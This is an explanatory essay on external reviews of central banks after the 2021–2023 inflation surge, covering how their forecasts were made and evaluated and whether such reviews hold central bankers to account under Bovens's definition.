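# External performance reviews of central banks after the 2021–2023 inflation surge

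## Central banks, their forecasts and the inflation of 2021–2023

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate. The United States has the Federal Reserve, Britain the Bank of England, the euro area the European Central Bank (ECB), and Australia and New Zealand each have a Reserve Bank. Each is responsible for keeping inflation, the yearly rise in the general level of prices, low and steady, and appointed officials rather than ministers make its decisions. In 2021 these five banks forecast that a burst of inflation would soon pass. Instead it climbed to its highest level in three decades or more, and both the banks and outsiders carried out reviews. Defenders of independent central banks regard such reviews as one way for unelected experts to answer for their mistakes, and the record since 2022 allows a test of that claim.

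### Interest rates, targets and committees

A central bank's interest rate affects prices only indirectly. Bank Rate, the British version, is the interest commercial banks earn on their deposits at the central bank, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report August 2021* (2021). A commercial bank that can earn 5% there without risk has no reason to lend to a household at 4%, so a rise in Bank Rate soon makes mortgages and business loans more expensive and saving more attractive. Households and firms then spend less, and firms facing weaker demand raise prices and wages by less. A higher rate also tends to strengthen the currency, which makes imports cheaper. A cut has the opposite effects. But rates cannot go far below zero, and when the 2020 pandemic drove them close to that floor, central banks also relied on buying bonds with newly created money to lower longer-term rates.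 In August 2021 Bank Rate stood at 0.1%, and the Bank of England was aiming for a stock of £895 billion of such bonds.

An inflation target is the rate of price increase at which a central bank aims, either on its government's instruction or by its own choice. It is often 2% a year rather than zero, because a little inflation leaves room to cut interest rates in a slump. The British government sets the target at 2%. New Zealand's law sets only the broad aim of stable prices, and a written remit gives the number. The version of the remit reproduced in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Introduction to the Monetary Policy Handbook* sets a range of 1% to 3%, with a focus on the 2% midpoint. The US Congress asked the Federal Reserve for maximum employment and stable prices, and the Federal Reserve itself defined stable prices as 2% inflation. The ECB also chose 2%. Australia aims for 2% to 3%.

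A policy committee sets the interest rate. In Britain and New Zealand it is called the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), and in the United States the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The ECB has a Governing Council, and in Australia in 2021 the Reserve Bank's board set the rate. Members serve fixed terms, and in ordinary times a minister cannot reverse their decisions.

The usual reason for keeping ministers out of interest-rate decisions is that they would be tempted to create surprise inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon published the best-known version in 1983. Let π be inflation, π* the target, and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while and firms hire more. A government therefore weighs a loss, ½(π − π*)²,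 against a gain, b(π − πᵉ), where b measures how much it wants the extra jobs. If it takes πᵉ as fixed, its best choice is π = π* + b. But workers and firms can work this out and expect π* + b from the start, so there is no surprise, employment does not rise, and inflation is above the target by b. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. New Zealand's parliament legislated for an independent central bank with a published target in 1989, and Britain's government gave control of interest rates to a committee in 1997.

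This argument is about motives. Even with the right motives, appointed officials can misread the economy, and in 2021 that was the problem, at least at first.

### Why committees act on forecasts

A change in the interest rate has little immediate effect. Borrowers on fixed-rate mortgages are affected only when they refinance, firms finish projects they have begun, and prices follow spending with a delay. Economists usually put the main effect on inflation at one to two years. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Statement August 2022* (2022) cited this delay as the reason for not trying to return inflation to target immediately. A committee that waited for high inflation before raising rates would be a year or two late, while one that raised rates after every jump in petrol prices would slow the economy just as the jump was fading.

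Monetary policy committees use projections to guide their decisions. In its May 2021 statement, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand called its practice "forecast targeting": it set policy so that it expected to meet its goals in the medium term, usually with inflation back at the midpoint of its target range within one to three years. Forecasts also influence the public. *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a 2025 paper on the Bank of England's record, notes that central banks use them to manage market expectations as well as to set policy.

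A central bank's central forecast is the main projection it publishes. In 2021, the Bank of England's central forecast was the path its committee thought most likely, and the Bank drew a fan of shaded bands around it wide enough to contain the outcome 90 times out of 100. The Federal Reserve has no such collective forecast. Each FOMC participant submits a figure, and the median serves as the headline. A scenario usually shows what would happen under a stated alternative assumption, but the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) called its main projection of August 2021 the "baseline scenario".

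Every central forecast depends on conditioning assumptions, which the forecaster takes as given instead of predicting. In August 2021 the Bank of England assumed that Bank Rate would follow the path implied by financial markets, reaching 0.5% three years later, that the government would keep to its announced tax and spending plans, that sterling would stay broadly flat, and that widespread Covid restrictions were over. It also assumed that oil, gas and electricity prices would follow futures markets for two quarters and then stay level. Wholesale gas prices had already risen by about 60% since May. The Bank noted that the effect of higher energy prices on inflation would fade after a year or so unless oil and gas prices kept rising, but its method ruled out any rise after the first two quarters.

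The other banks did much the same. The ECB (2021) assumed in its September projections that oil would fall from $67.8 a barrel in 2021 to $64.1 in 2023, that the exchange rate would not change, and that short-term interest rates would stay at −0.5%. The RBA's *Forecast Table* (2021) assumed oil at $70 a barrel and an interest rate in line with market pricing. Central banks have no special insight into oil prices, and market prices are a defensible stand-in. But a reader who sees only the headline number can easily miss how much it depends on the assumptions.

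The Federal Reserve made a more unusual assumption. In its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), each participant forecast inflation assuming the interest-rate path that he or she judged most likely to satisfy the bank's mandate. Such forecasts lean towards 2% in their later years, because a participant who expected inflation to stay high would ordinarily also assume tighter policy.

### The surge

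Several shocks arrived close together. As vaccination spread in 2021 and governments lifted restrictions, households that had saved heavily during lockdowns began to spend. They spent more than usual on goods because many services were still hard to buy. Factories and ports could not keep up, so shipping costs rose and some parts ran short. Governments were still supporting incomes. The ECB put emergency fiscal support in the euro area at 4.6% of annual output in 2021, and the Bank of England thought the American stimulus particularly large by international standards. Energy prices climbed through 2021, and energy and food prices jumped again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, put the rise in Britain's oil and gas prices in 2022 at 170%. The contribution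 of the central banks' own low interest rates to inflation is disputed.

British inflation rose from 0.7% in March 2021 to 2.5% in June and 3.2% in August, far enough above target that the governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write an open letter of explanation to the finance minister (Bank of England, 2021). That summer, the Bank's policy committee expected, as its central case, that the pressures would be transitory. New Zealand's committee took a similar view, describing the recent increases as largely temporary in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Statement August 2021* (2021). It kept its rate at 0.25% that month, when the country had just gone back into lockdown.

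Federal Reserve officials repeatedly raised their inflation forecasts during 2021. Their median forecast for that year was 2.4% in March, 3.4% in June, 4.2% in September and 5.3% in December. In a Federal Reserve comparison, private forecasts never differed from these by more than 0.2 points. The officials' median forecast for 2022 was only 2.2% in September and 2.6% in December. That month, 15 of the 18 participants judged the risks to the 2022 forecast to be on the upside, yet the highest figure any of them submitted was 3.2%. The Federal Reserve also published a range, based on forecasting errors over the previous 20 years, that should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. Its upper limit was 3.5%. Inflation had been mostly stable over those 20 years, and in 2022 it exceeded that limit by more than two points.

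The table compares the forecasts each bank published in August or September 2021 with what happened. The New Zealand forecasts come from Central Bank News (2021).

| Area | Forecast for 2022, made August–September 2021 | Outcome | Peak | First rate rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% (year to fourth quarter) | just under 6% | about 7%, June 2022 | March 2022 |
| Britain | 3.3% (year to third quarter) | 10.0% | 11.1%, October 2022 | December 2021 |
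| Euro area | 1.7% (average for the year) | 8.4% | 10.6%, October 2022 | July 2022 |
| Australia | 1¾% (year to December) | 7.8% | 7.8%, December quarter 2022 | May 2022 |
| New Zealand | 2.9% (year to June); 2.2% (year to December) | 7.3%; 7.2% | 7.3%, June quarter 2022 | October 2021 |

Outcomes and peaks are official statistics. The American row uses the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which the Federal Reserve targets. The more familiar consumer price index peaked at 9.1%. The rows cover different periods and use different price indices, so they are better for comparing each forecast with its outcome than for ranking the banks.

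The committees raised rates quickly once they started. New Zealand's committee raised its rate at every meeting from October 2021, and by August 2022 it had made an unprecedented four half-point rises in a row, according to the Shepparton News. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its rate by three-quarters of a point, its first rise of that size since 1994, the Lincoln Daily News' *Once feted for pandemic heroics* reported. The ECB was the last to start. Its president, Christine Lagarde, had said in December 2021 that a rise in 2022 was unlikely, but six months later she was preparing one. The Business Standard's *World's central banks got it wrong on inflation* quoted her defence that "all forecasters of repute have actually made the same mistake". By late 2023 policy rates ranged from 4% in the euro area to about 5.5% in the United States and New Zealand, and inflation was below 5%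 in all five economies.

Evidence supports Lagarde's defence. In *Cruising to victory or a dead heat?*, Håkanson and Laséen (2024), two economists at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, compared ten central banks' forecasts of average inflation in 2022, made from 2020 to 2022. They calculated each bank's root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. These errors ranged from 3.5 percentage points for Norway and Canada to nearly 10 for Poland and the Czech Republic. Håkanson and Laséen then divided each error by the range of that country's inflation since 2013, reasoning that volatile inflation is harder to predict. After that adjustment the ten banks were almost level, at 0.5 or 0.6. None had foreseen the surge before the end of 2021 or early 2022.

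The adjustment is generous, as the two authors concede. If a bank raised rates late and so let inflation climb further, the wider range shrinks its measured error. A mistake that everybody made is still a mistake, though it is harder to blame on one committee. They were less forgiving of the Riksbank itself, granting that it would probably have forecast better in late 2021 and early 2022 if it had paid more attention to inflation abroad.

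### The reviews that followed

By July 2022 the Australian government had launched a review of its central bank, and BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Liz Truss, then campaigning to become Britain's prime minister, had suggested she might change the Bank of England's mandate. The economists Goodhart and Pradhan attributed any policy mistakes by the big central banks in 2021 and 2022 largely to forecasting errors. Britain's review therefore focused on forecasting. The Bank's governing board, the Court, announced in July 2023 that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would lead the review, and the Bank of England (2024) published it the following April.

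The reviews differed in who wrote them and what they were asked to cover. A central bank writes its own self-review, even if outsiders read the draft, while outsiders write an independent review, whoever commissions it. New Zealand has had one of each, and the Otago Daily Times reported on the independent one when the government released it in 2026. A review's written instructions, or terms of reference, matter as much as who writes it. Bernanke's review covered how the Bank of England forecasts and explains itself under great uncertainty, rather than whether its committee set the right interest rate. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Review* (2025) covered its strategy statement and communications, but the 2% goal was not a focus. The ECB assessed its own strategy in 2025 and had no outside review comparable to the British or Australian ones.

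| Bank | Year | Commissioner | Authors | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 2022 | The bank, under a duty in its governing law | The bank | Its own monetary policy over the previous five years |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | 2023 | Australian government | Carolyn Wilkins, Renée Fry-McKibbin and Gordon de Brouwer | The bank's objectives, policy framework, governance and culture |
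| Riksbank (Sweden) | 2023 | Finance committee of the Swedish parliament | John Hassler, Per Krusell and Anna Seim | Swedish monetary policy in 2022 |
| Bank of England | 2024 | The Bank's Court | Ben Bernanke | Forecasting, and its use in decisions and communication, in times of large shocks |
| Federal Reserve | 2025 | The Federal Reserve | The FOMC, drawing on staff research | Strategy statement and communications tools |
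| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 2026 | New Zealand government | Athanasios Orphanides and David Archer | The policy committee's pandemic-era decisions and the analysis around them |

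## What accountability requires, and the argument that a review supplies it

Each of those reviews ended in a published document, which informs people but does not by itself hold anyone to account. Whether the reviews made central bankers answer for 2021–2023 therefore depends on what accountability requires. Politicians use the word so freely that it can mean little more than good government. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), one precise enough to test an institution against.

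### Bovens's definition

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation. The forum might be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and, like a court, it need not have appointed the actor. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability, even in a weak form. When all of them are present, how well the accountability works is a matter of degree.

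*Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* (Lastra 2025), by a law professor who advised a House of Lords inquiry into the Bank of England, lists Britain's accountability arrangements. The Bank's policy committee publishes its decisions and minutes, and a report every quarter. The governor writes to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. Committees of both houses of Parliament question officials, and the policy committee also answers to the Bank's Court. Publishing minutes does not meet Bovens's definition, because no particular person or body receives them and can insist on a better answer. A parliamentary hearing comes much closer, because officials explain themselves to members of Parliament, who can press them and publish a verdict.

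Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible. A parliamentary committee that could do nothing, directly or indirectly, in response to a governor's answers would not be holding the governor to account. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, get results without formal power to punish, and because a forum may approve of what it hears. Having to explain a failure in front of television cameras can count, as can a consequence that someone else imposes. An audit office that finds waste usually cannot order an agency to stop it, but it can report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this "diagonal" accountability. Outside reviewers have no power over a central bank, so if a review holds the bank to account,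 it must do so in this way.

Answerability is the duty to explain one's decisions and answer questions about them. A sanction is a penalty for an office-holder's or institution's poor performance, such as refusing reappointment or taking away powers. Bovens's "consequences" include praise and embarrassment as well as sanctions.

### Transparency, learning, responsibility and control

Transparency is the degree to which information is available. *Central Bank Accountability and Judicial Review*, by Goodhart and Lastra, distinguishes it from accountability, which requires an official to defend a decision and not only disclose it. The Federal Reserve published its officials' inflation forecasts throughout 2021, so anyone could see how low they were. When the chair testifies to Congress, members can ask why the forecasts were so low.

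Bovens gives three reasons for wanting accountability: democratic control, the prevention of abuses of power, and learning. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Learning can happen without a forum, as when staff find and repair a flaw in a forecasting model without telling anyone outside the bank. A governor may also give a parliament a full and honest account of a mistake and then repeat it. A review with sensible recommendations may therefore improve a central bank's forecasting without making anyone answerable for the forecasts it got wrong.

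Responsibility concerns whose task or fault something was, and it exists whether or not anyone asks for an account. A person can also account for something he or she did not do, as when a minister answers in parliament for the errors of civil servants. Responsibility and accountability are easily confused because people also use "accountable" to praise someone with a strong sense of responsibility. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue of this kind from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. A governor who worries about rising prices has the virtue, but outsiders can get information they can rely on only through the mechanism.

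Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct in advance, such as the annual letter in which the British finance minister defines price stability for the Bank of England. Accountability works mostly after the fact, through explanation, although officials may decide differently if they expect hard questions. Central bank independence removes nearly all advance control over interest rates, apart from the target itself, so more depends on accountability afterwards.

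### Who can question a central bank?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has done the most to argue that the usual economic case for independence does not settle the question of accountability. When Fox (2018) asked him in *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power* why countries shield central bankers from politics, he said the good reason was that technocrats can stick to low and stable inflation. But in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) maintained that arguments made in economic terms are nowhere near enough to justify such institutions in a democracy. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he says the difficulty is that citizens cannot vote out their unelected governors and judges cannot make up for that.

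Paul Tucker's book *Unelected Power* proposes principles for delegating power, several of which bind the legislature. According to a review in The American Interest (2018), elected politicians should give the agency a clear goal that they can monitor, or a clear ranking of goals, and should plan the monitoring in advance. If they decide that the agency is failing, they should have to object publicly and explicitly. An inflation target fits the requirement for a clear, monitorable goal well, because anyone can see that 10% inflation is above a 2% target. But a committee's decisions, which it controls, are harder to monitor than the outcome.

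Charles Goodhart, an early member of the Bank of England's policy committee, and Rosa Lastra make a similar argument from law. They call their model "accountable independence". The statute that creates a central bank makes it legitimate at first but not for ever, so the bank must keep explaining its decisions against some criteria and take responsibility for any fault or damage. They warn that too little accountability produces a state within the state and too much makes independence useless. They also show why courts are a poor forum for judging interest-rate mistakes. Judges in the European Union review whether the ECB exceeded its legal powers, not the content of its choices. The United States has no mechanism for judicial review of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. When German citizens challenged an ECB bond-buying plan, a senior adviser to the EU's highest court urged judges to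 be cautious in a technical field where the ECB had the expertise, and the court upheld the plan in 2015.

Europe's debate is sharpest over the ECB, whose independence rests on a treaty. In *Reconciling Independence and Accountability at the European Central Bank*, Dawson, Bobić and Maricut-Akbik (2019) reject the view, often expressed by central banks, that independence and accountability are complementary and that a bank's independence is more secure the more openly it explains itself. They separate procedural accountability, which covers how the ECB reached a decision, from substantive accountability, which covers the decision itself. Substantive accountability requires an institution to justify what it did, change ill-conceived policies, and be able to make amends for errors of judgement rather than of process. They criticise the ECB for providing plenty of procedural accountability but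 little substantive accountability, and argue that a well-staffed institution can do this indefinitely without difficulty.

Two of their examples come from the ECB's supervision of banks. In 2015 it consulted on a rule to harmonise certain exemptions for banks across the euro area, and respondents questioned whether it had the power to do so and whether so much harmonisation was proportionate. The ECB defended the rule mainly by arguing that its mandate covered it. This let officials avoid the question of whether the rule was a good one, even though a narrow mandate should make an institution easier to judge by setting a clear standard.

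The other example concerns the European Parliament. In June 2017 the ECB declared three banks in Spain and Italy to be failing or likely to fail. Members of the Parliament sent ten letters that June and July about the Spanish bank alone, and they spent much of a June hearing asking whether the ECB had known of the troubles at Banco Popolare, one of the Italian banks. Officials refused to discuss individual banks, citing professional secrecy. In August the ECB published its three assessments with the confidential parts removed. Dawson and colleagues found that the members did not mention the three cases again in their letters or at hearings with the head of supervision. One episode in bank supervision proves little about interest rates, and some members may have read the assessments and been satisfied. Still, once the ECB had answered the complaint about secrecy, nobody asked whether it had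 acted well.

### The argument for review

Dawson and colleagues also explain why parliaments find this work so hard. Legislators give power to experts partly because the experts know more, but that gap in knowledge makes it hard for legislators to check what the experts do. They also delegate to make a policy credible by keeping politics out of it, so when they later try to correct the policy, the agency or their opponents can present the correction as political interference.

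A review by outside experts seems to answer both problems. Lastra thinks a central bank that misses its target must explain to Parliament why and how, including whether groupthink, faulty models or neglect of the money supply played a part. A legislator cannot settle such questions alone, but a team of economists with access to the bank's files might. She wants new forms of accountability for the Bank of England, including audits and independent evaluation offices.

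1. Voters and legislators cannot judge monetary policy unaided.
2. Expert reviewers can tell error from bad luck.
3. The reviewers are independent of the people they judge.
4. The reviewers' terms of reference reach the decisions themselves.
5. Someone with power acts on what the reviewers find.
6. Therefore, a review after the event holds a central bank to account.

The first premise gives the reason for having a review. The next three are meant to secure informed questioning and a fair judgement, and the fifth supplies the consequences in Bovens's definition. But the list omits another part of that definition, because no premise requires the committee to explain itself to the reviewers. Reviewers could work only from published documents, never hear a policymaker defend a vote, and still satisfy premises 2, 3 and 4. The argument therefore needs a further premise that officials must answer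 either the reviewers' questions or a parliament's later questions about the findings.

Premise 5 is also too strong as stated. If the reviewers conclude that the committee decided well, nobody needs to act, and the committee has still given its account. Bovens requires a realistic possibility that somebody would act if the findings called for it.

The other premises are harder to satisfy together than separately. People who can tell a monetary policy error from bad luck have mostly spent their careers among central bankers. Bernanke had chaired the Federal Reserve. Of the two outsiders who reviewed New Zealand's decisions, Athanasios Orphanides had been governor of the central bank of Cyprus and David Archer had worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Such people can be independent of a particular committee and still share its assumptions. Lastra reports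 that the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Lords inquiry that students learn one family of models at university and carry it into research departments and then into central banks. If most economists misread the economy in 2021, a reviewer who is an economist may be inclined to call the mistake bad luck. Someone from outside economics would not have that bias but probably could not find the mistake.

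The first premise is similarly difficult to join to the fifth. If legislators cannot judge monetary policy, they cannot directly judge a review of it, yet they must act on that review. They have to take the findings largely on trust, although a layperson can check who appointed the reviewers, who paid them, and whether the central bank edited the draft. Independence matters so much to the argument partly because legislators must rely on it in place of a technical judgement they cannot make.

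The argument's premises held to varying degrees after 2021. Economists dispute how much of the inflation came from low interest rates, which makes it harder to separate error from luck. New Zealand's central bank conducted the country's first review itself. Bernanke's terms of reference did not cover the rate decisions. A parliament or government can also decline to act on a review's findings. Lastra calls the British government's rejection of some of the Lords inquiry's recommendations a missed opportunity.

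### Four cases

A definition is useful if it gives sensible answers in awkward cases, such as that of a careful but unlucky committee. Suppose a committee faces a price shock and must either hold its interest rate or raise it. The figures below represent the harm to the public in arbitrary units, and the last column assumes the shock has an 80% chance of fading.

| Decision | Shock fades | Shock lasts | Expected harm |
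|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Raise the rate | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |

The committee estimates on good grounds that the shock has an 80% chance of fading, compares the options and holds rates, but the shock lasts. The public suffers 6 units of harm instead of the 2 it would have suffered under a rate rise, and the forecast was plainly wrong. But the committee made no policy error, if a policy error is a decision worse than another that was open to it, given what it knew or should have known. Someone who looks only at the outcome will blame the committee, while someone who examines the reasoning will ask whether 80% was a reasonable figure. Holding is the better choice only if the chance of fading is above two-thirds, so at 60% the committee should have raised rates. When reviewers put these questions to the committee and accept its answers, they hold it to account in Bovens's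 full sense, because a favourable verdict is also a judgement.

Suppose a careless committee holds the rate because it held last time, and nobody asks how likely the shock is to fade. The shock fades, inflation returns to target, and harm is 1 unit, the lowest in the table. Inflation has not strayed far enough for the British governor to have to write a letter, and legislators turn to other matters. The forum still has all its powers but no reason to use them, so the arrangement meets the definition of accountability without working in practice. If governments commission reviews only after bad outcomes, this committee will never face one, and other committees will learn that they are judged only on results.

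Reviews on a fixed timetable would partly solve that. New Zealand's five-yearly review already works this way. Levin (2023), in *Principles & Practical Recommendations for Strengthening the Governance and Accountability*, a paper that Australia's review commissioned, proposed that the RBA's board evaluate its policy framework every five years, regardless of elections. But both are self-reviews, and examining a framework differs from examining decisions. Reviewers could only catch the careless committee if its records showed its reasoning or the lack of it.

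The terms of reference for New Zealand's 2026 review gave "support accountability" as its first purpose. Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank of New Zealand economist, objected in *Once over fairly lightly*, a post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, that the reviewers treated the committee as a whole, did not examine any member's part in the mistakes they found, and never used the members' names in the body of the report. He also pointed out that the terms of reference left out the people whose job was to hold the committee to account: the bank's board, the Treasury and the finance minister.

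Bovens's scheme gives some defence to reviewers who do not name individuals. Outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to a collective decision, which he calls the problem of many hands, and a forum can respond by treating the organisation or the group as the actor. He thinks that holding every member answerable for the whole is usually unjust, but may suit small bodies whose members decide together, such as cabinets. A policy committee is also such a body, so a report without names can still be part of an accountability relationship, provided that the committee as a whole can face some consequence, such as a change in its powers or composition. But such a report gives a minister little help in deciding whether to reappoint a particular member.

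Levin would try to prevent the problem by putting every decision to a vote and making each member answer for their own vote. It is uncertain whether this would reveal much, because by his count only two of the 174 votes that FOMC members cast in 2021 and 2022 were dissents. When almost everyone votes the same way, the voting record shows that the members were wrong together, and a reviewer who wants to distinguish between them needs to know what they argued before the vote.

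Finally, a legislature may not act on a report at all. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so inaction alone does not show whether the committee was held accountable. The legislature might have read the report, debated it and decided that the committee deserved no penalty, or it might never have opened it, and these can look the same from outside. The European Parliament's silence over the three failing banks is hard to interpret for this reason. Tucker's requirement that politicians object publicly when they think an agency is failing would help only if they also had to give a view when they thought it was not. The ambiguity shrinks over time. If report after report criticises a committee and nothing follows, its members will stop treating consequences as a possibility, and by Bovens's test the relationship will have become the mere provision of information.

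### Whether answerability is enough

People disagree about whether central bankers' duty to explain means anything if they face no consequences for any mistake, however bad. Few think that a central banker should lose office for an honest mistake in a pandemic.

Those who want sanctions argue from incentives. A large institution with its own research staff can easily produce an explanation, and legislators will often be unable to show that it is wrong. Dawson and colleagues fear that accountability is then reduced to an administrative exercise. Bovens argues that officials look for better ways of working because they might otherwise be penalised for their errors. Voters can remove ministers, while central bankers serve fixed terms and can usually be removed early for misconduct but not for bad judgement. On this view, a review that cannot affect anyone's position leaves the public with less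 control over the officials who set interest rates than over a local councillor.

By contrast, Levin's recommendations to Australia would limit sanctions. He would allow dismissal only for malfeasance, give every member a single term with no reappointment, and bar ministers from overriding decisions. His reason is the one that led governments to make central banks independent, which is that the people who impose sanctions are usually politicians with an interest in lower interest rates. A member who hopes for a second term has a motive to please whoever grants it. Levin's example is from 2017, when President Trump considered reappointing Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve but chose Jerome Powell because he wanted his own person in the job, without any finding that Yellen had performed poorly.

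Sanctions can also distort decisions when politicians act in good faith but judge by results. In the earlier example, the committee faces an 80% chance that the shock will fade. Holding the rate is better for the public, with an expected harm of 2.0 units compared with 2.8 for raising it. But a member who expects to lose their post if inflation runs high will be tempted to raise the rate anyway.

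Levin wants officials to be accountable. He would publish the vote count and the reasons for dissent after each meeting, detailed minutes soon afterwards, and a full transcript perhaps five years later, and he accepts that a legislature may change the law. Bovens would count the embarrassment of a bad transcript as a consequence, so the two partly agree, but they disagree about whether embarrassment is enough.

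Whether accountability requires the power to dismiss officials probably depends on what the forum is trying to achieve. If the aim is to find out what went wrong, the threat of dismissal may do harm, since officials who fear for their posts have a strong incentive to defend the forecast rather than examine its errors. Democratic control is more demanding. Bovens's test there is whether elected bodies can get officials to change their behaviour, and a governor can face hard questions from a committee and then carry on as before. A legislature can instead rewrite the central bank's mandate or change who sits on its policy committee, which avoids giving a minister power over any one member's job. But members leave and laws take time to pass, so these changes often affect successors rather than the officials who made the decision.

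## Forecast errors and policy errors

Before anyone can sanction or clear a central banker over the 2021–2023 inflation surge, somebody has to establish what the mistake was. Most of the published evidence concerns forecasts. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so inflation of 7% after a forecast of 3% is an error of 4 percentage points, whether or not anybody was to blame. A policy error is a decision that was wrong given what the committee knew or should have known, and either kind of error can happen without the other.

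### Splitting a forecast error

A central forecast rests on conditioning assumptions, so staff can work out afterwards how much of an error came from them. For each assumption they take the miss, meaning the actual value minus the assumed one, and multiply it by that variable's estimated effect on inflation:

error = sum of (miss on each assumption × its effect on inflation) + remainder

The effects come from the bank's economic models. The remainder covers everything else, such as a model that misdescribes how prices respond, a judgement that staff or policymakers added to the model's results, or a shock to something outside the list of assumptions.

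In this invented example, a bank forecasts inflation of 3% a year ahead and the outcome is 7%.

| Assumption | Assumed | Actual | Effect on inflation | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas price | up 10% | up 60% | 0.04 points per 1% rise | +2.0 |
| Exchange rate | no change | down 5% | 0.1 points per 1% fall | +0.5 |
| Interest rate | 1% | 2% | −0.3 points per point | −0.3 |
| All assumptions | | | | +2.2 |
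| Remainder | | | | +1.8 |

Suppose the bank's records show the model alone gave 3.5%, and the committee lowered this to 3% because it expected shops to absorb some of their costs. Then judgement accounts for 0.5 points of the remainder, and the model or unlisted events account for the other 1.3 points.

The estimated effects are the weak point. If a 1% rise in the gas price really adds 0.06 points to inflation, gas accounts for 3.0 points of the error and the remainder shrinks to 0.8. Gas then explains three-quarters of the error instead of half, though only the bank's model has changed, not its information about gas prices. The split therefore depends on whether staff use the model they had at the time or a later one. The old model leaves its mistake about gas visible in the remainder, while a later model moves it into the gas row, where it looks like bad luck rather than a modelling error.

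### Testing a run of forecasts

One large error is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so economists test many forecasts together. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the tests that Bank of England staff now use.

Bias is the average error. A forecaster who misses by +1, −1, +1 and −1 has a bias of zero. One who misses by +1 every time has a bias of 1, and would have done better by adding a point to every forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, is 1 for both because it ignores the direction of the misses.

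The result of a bias test depends heavily on the period it covers. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) reported that euro-area projections from 1999 to 2022 tested as unbiased even with the surge included. They acknowledged that this was partly because earlier forecasts that were too high, mostly between 2013 and 2016, offset the low forecasts made during the surge. For the same reason, an ECB (2024) article on inflation projections since 2000 used tests that allow a forecaster's performance to change over time.

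An RMSE of 3.7 points is hard to interpret alone, so economists compare it with the RMSE of a simple benchmark, usually an autoregressive model, which predicts inflation only from recent inflation. They divide the benchmark's RMSE by the bank's, and a ratio above 1 means that the bank was more accurate. A war or a pandemic makes both forecasts worse, so the ratio removes some of the effect of luck.

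Efficiency tests ask whether a forecaster could have predicted the errors from what was known at the time. One method fits the line

outcome = a + b × forecast

to past data. A forecaster who uses information well should have a near 0 and b near 1. If b is 0.5, a forecast one point above normal has typically preceded an outcome only half a point above normal, so the forecaster was overreacting. Another test looks at revisions. If one upward revision tends to follow another, staff are absorbing news too slowly. It is also possible to test the links between variables. Two Bank of England economists, Kanngiesser and Willems, did this in a 2024 study: if inflation tends to exceed its forecast whenever staff forecast high wage growth, the forecasts understate the effect of wages on prices.

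Forecast efficiency matters most for policy, because a committee could have avoided a predictable error. But passing an efficiency test is weak evidence of it when errors are few and volatile. Abiry and colleagues found no significant link between revisions and errors in the Bank's inflation forecasts. At nine quarters ahead, their estimate was −2.67 with a standard error of 3.57, which is compatible with severe overreaction, underreaction or neither.

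### The Bank of England's report of January 2026

Bernanke had recommended that staff regularly explain significant forecast errors, and the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) was part of the response. Staff examined forecasts published from February 2015 to August 2025 for inflation, output growth, wage growth and unemployment, in the current quarter and one, two and three years ahead. Because statisticians revise output and wage figures, staff compared forecasts with data published three years after the event where these existed.

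The comparison used forecasts from four sources. The first was an autoregressive model, and the second was a larger statistical model linking 20 variables. The third was COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, which staff ran without adding judgement. The fourth was the average of the outside forecasters the Bank surveys. Staff re-estimated the three models each quarter, using only the data available at the time.

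The Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. The table gives the ratio of each comparison forecaster's inflation RMSE to the Bank's over the whole decade.

| Comparison forecaster | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20-variable model | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
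| Autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outside forecasters | not available | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Staff concluded that none of the alternatives would have outperformed the Bank, and that general volatility explains much of the deterioration in forecasts since the pandemic. The figures support this, but the Bank had a clear advantage only in forecasting the current quarter, for which its staff used recent data that the models lacked. When Abiry and colleagues gave the 20-variable model the staff's estimate for the current quarter, that advantage disappeared. Two years ahead, when interest rates have most of their effect, a formula that used only past inflation did as well as the Bank.

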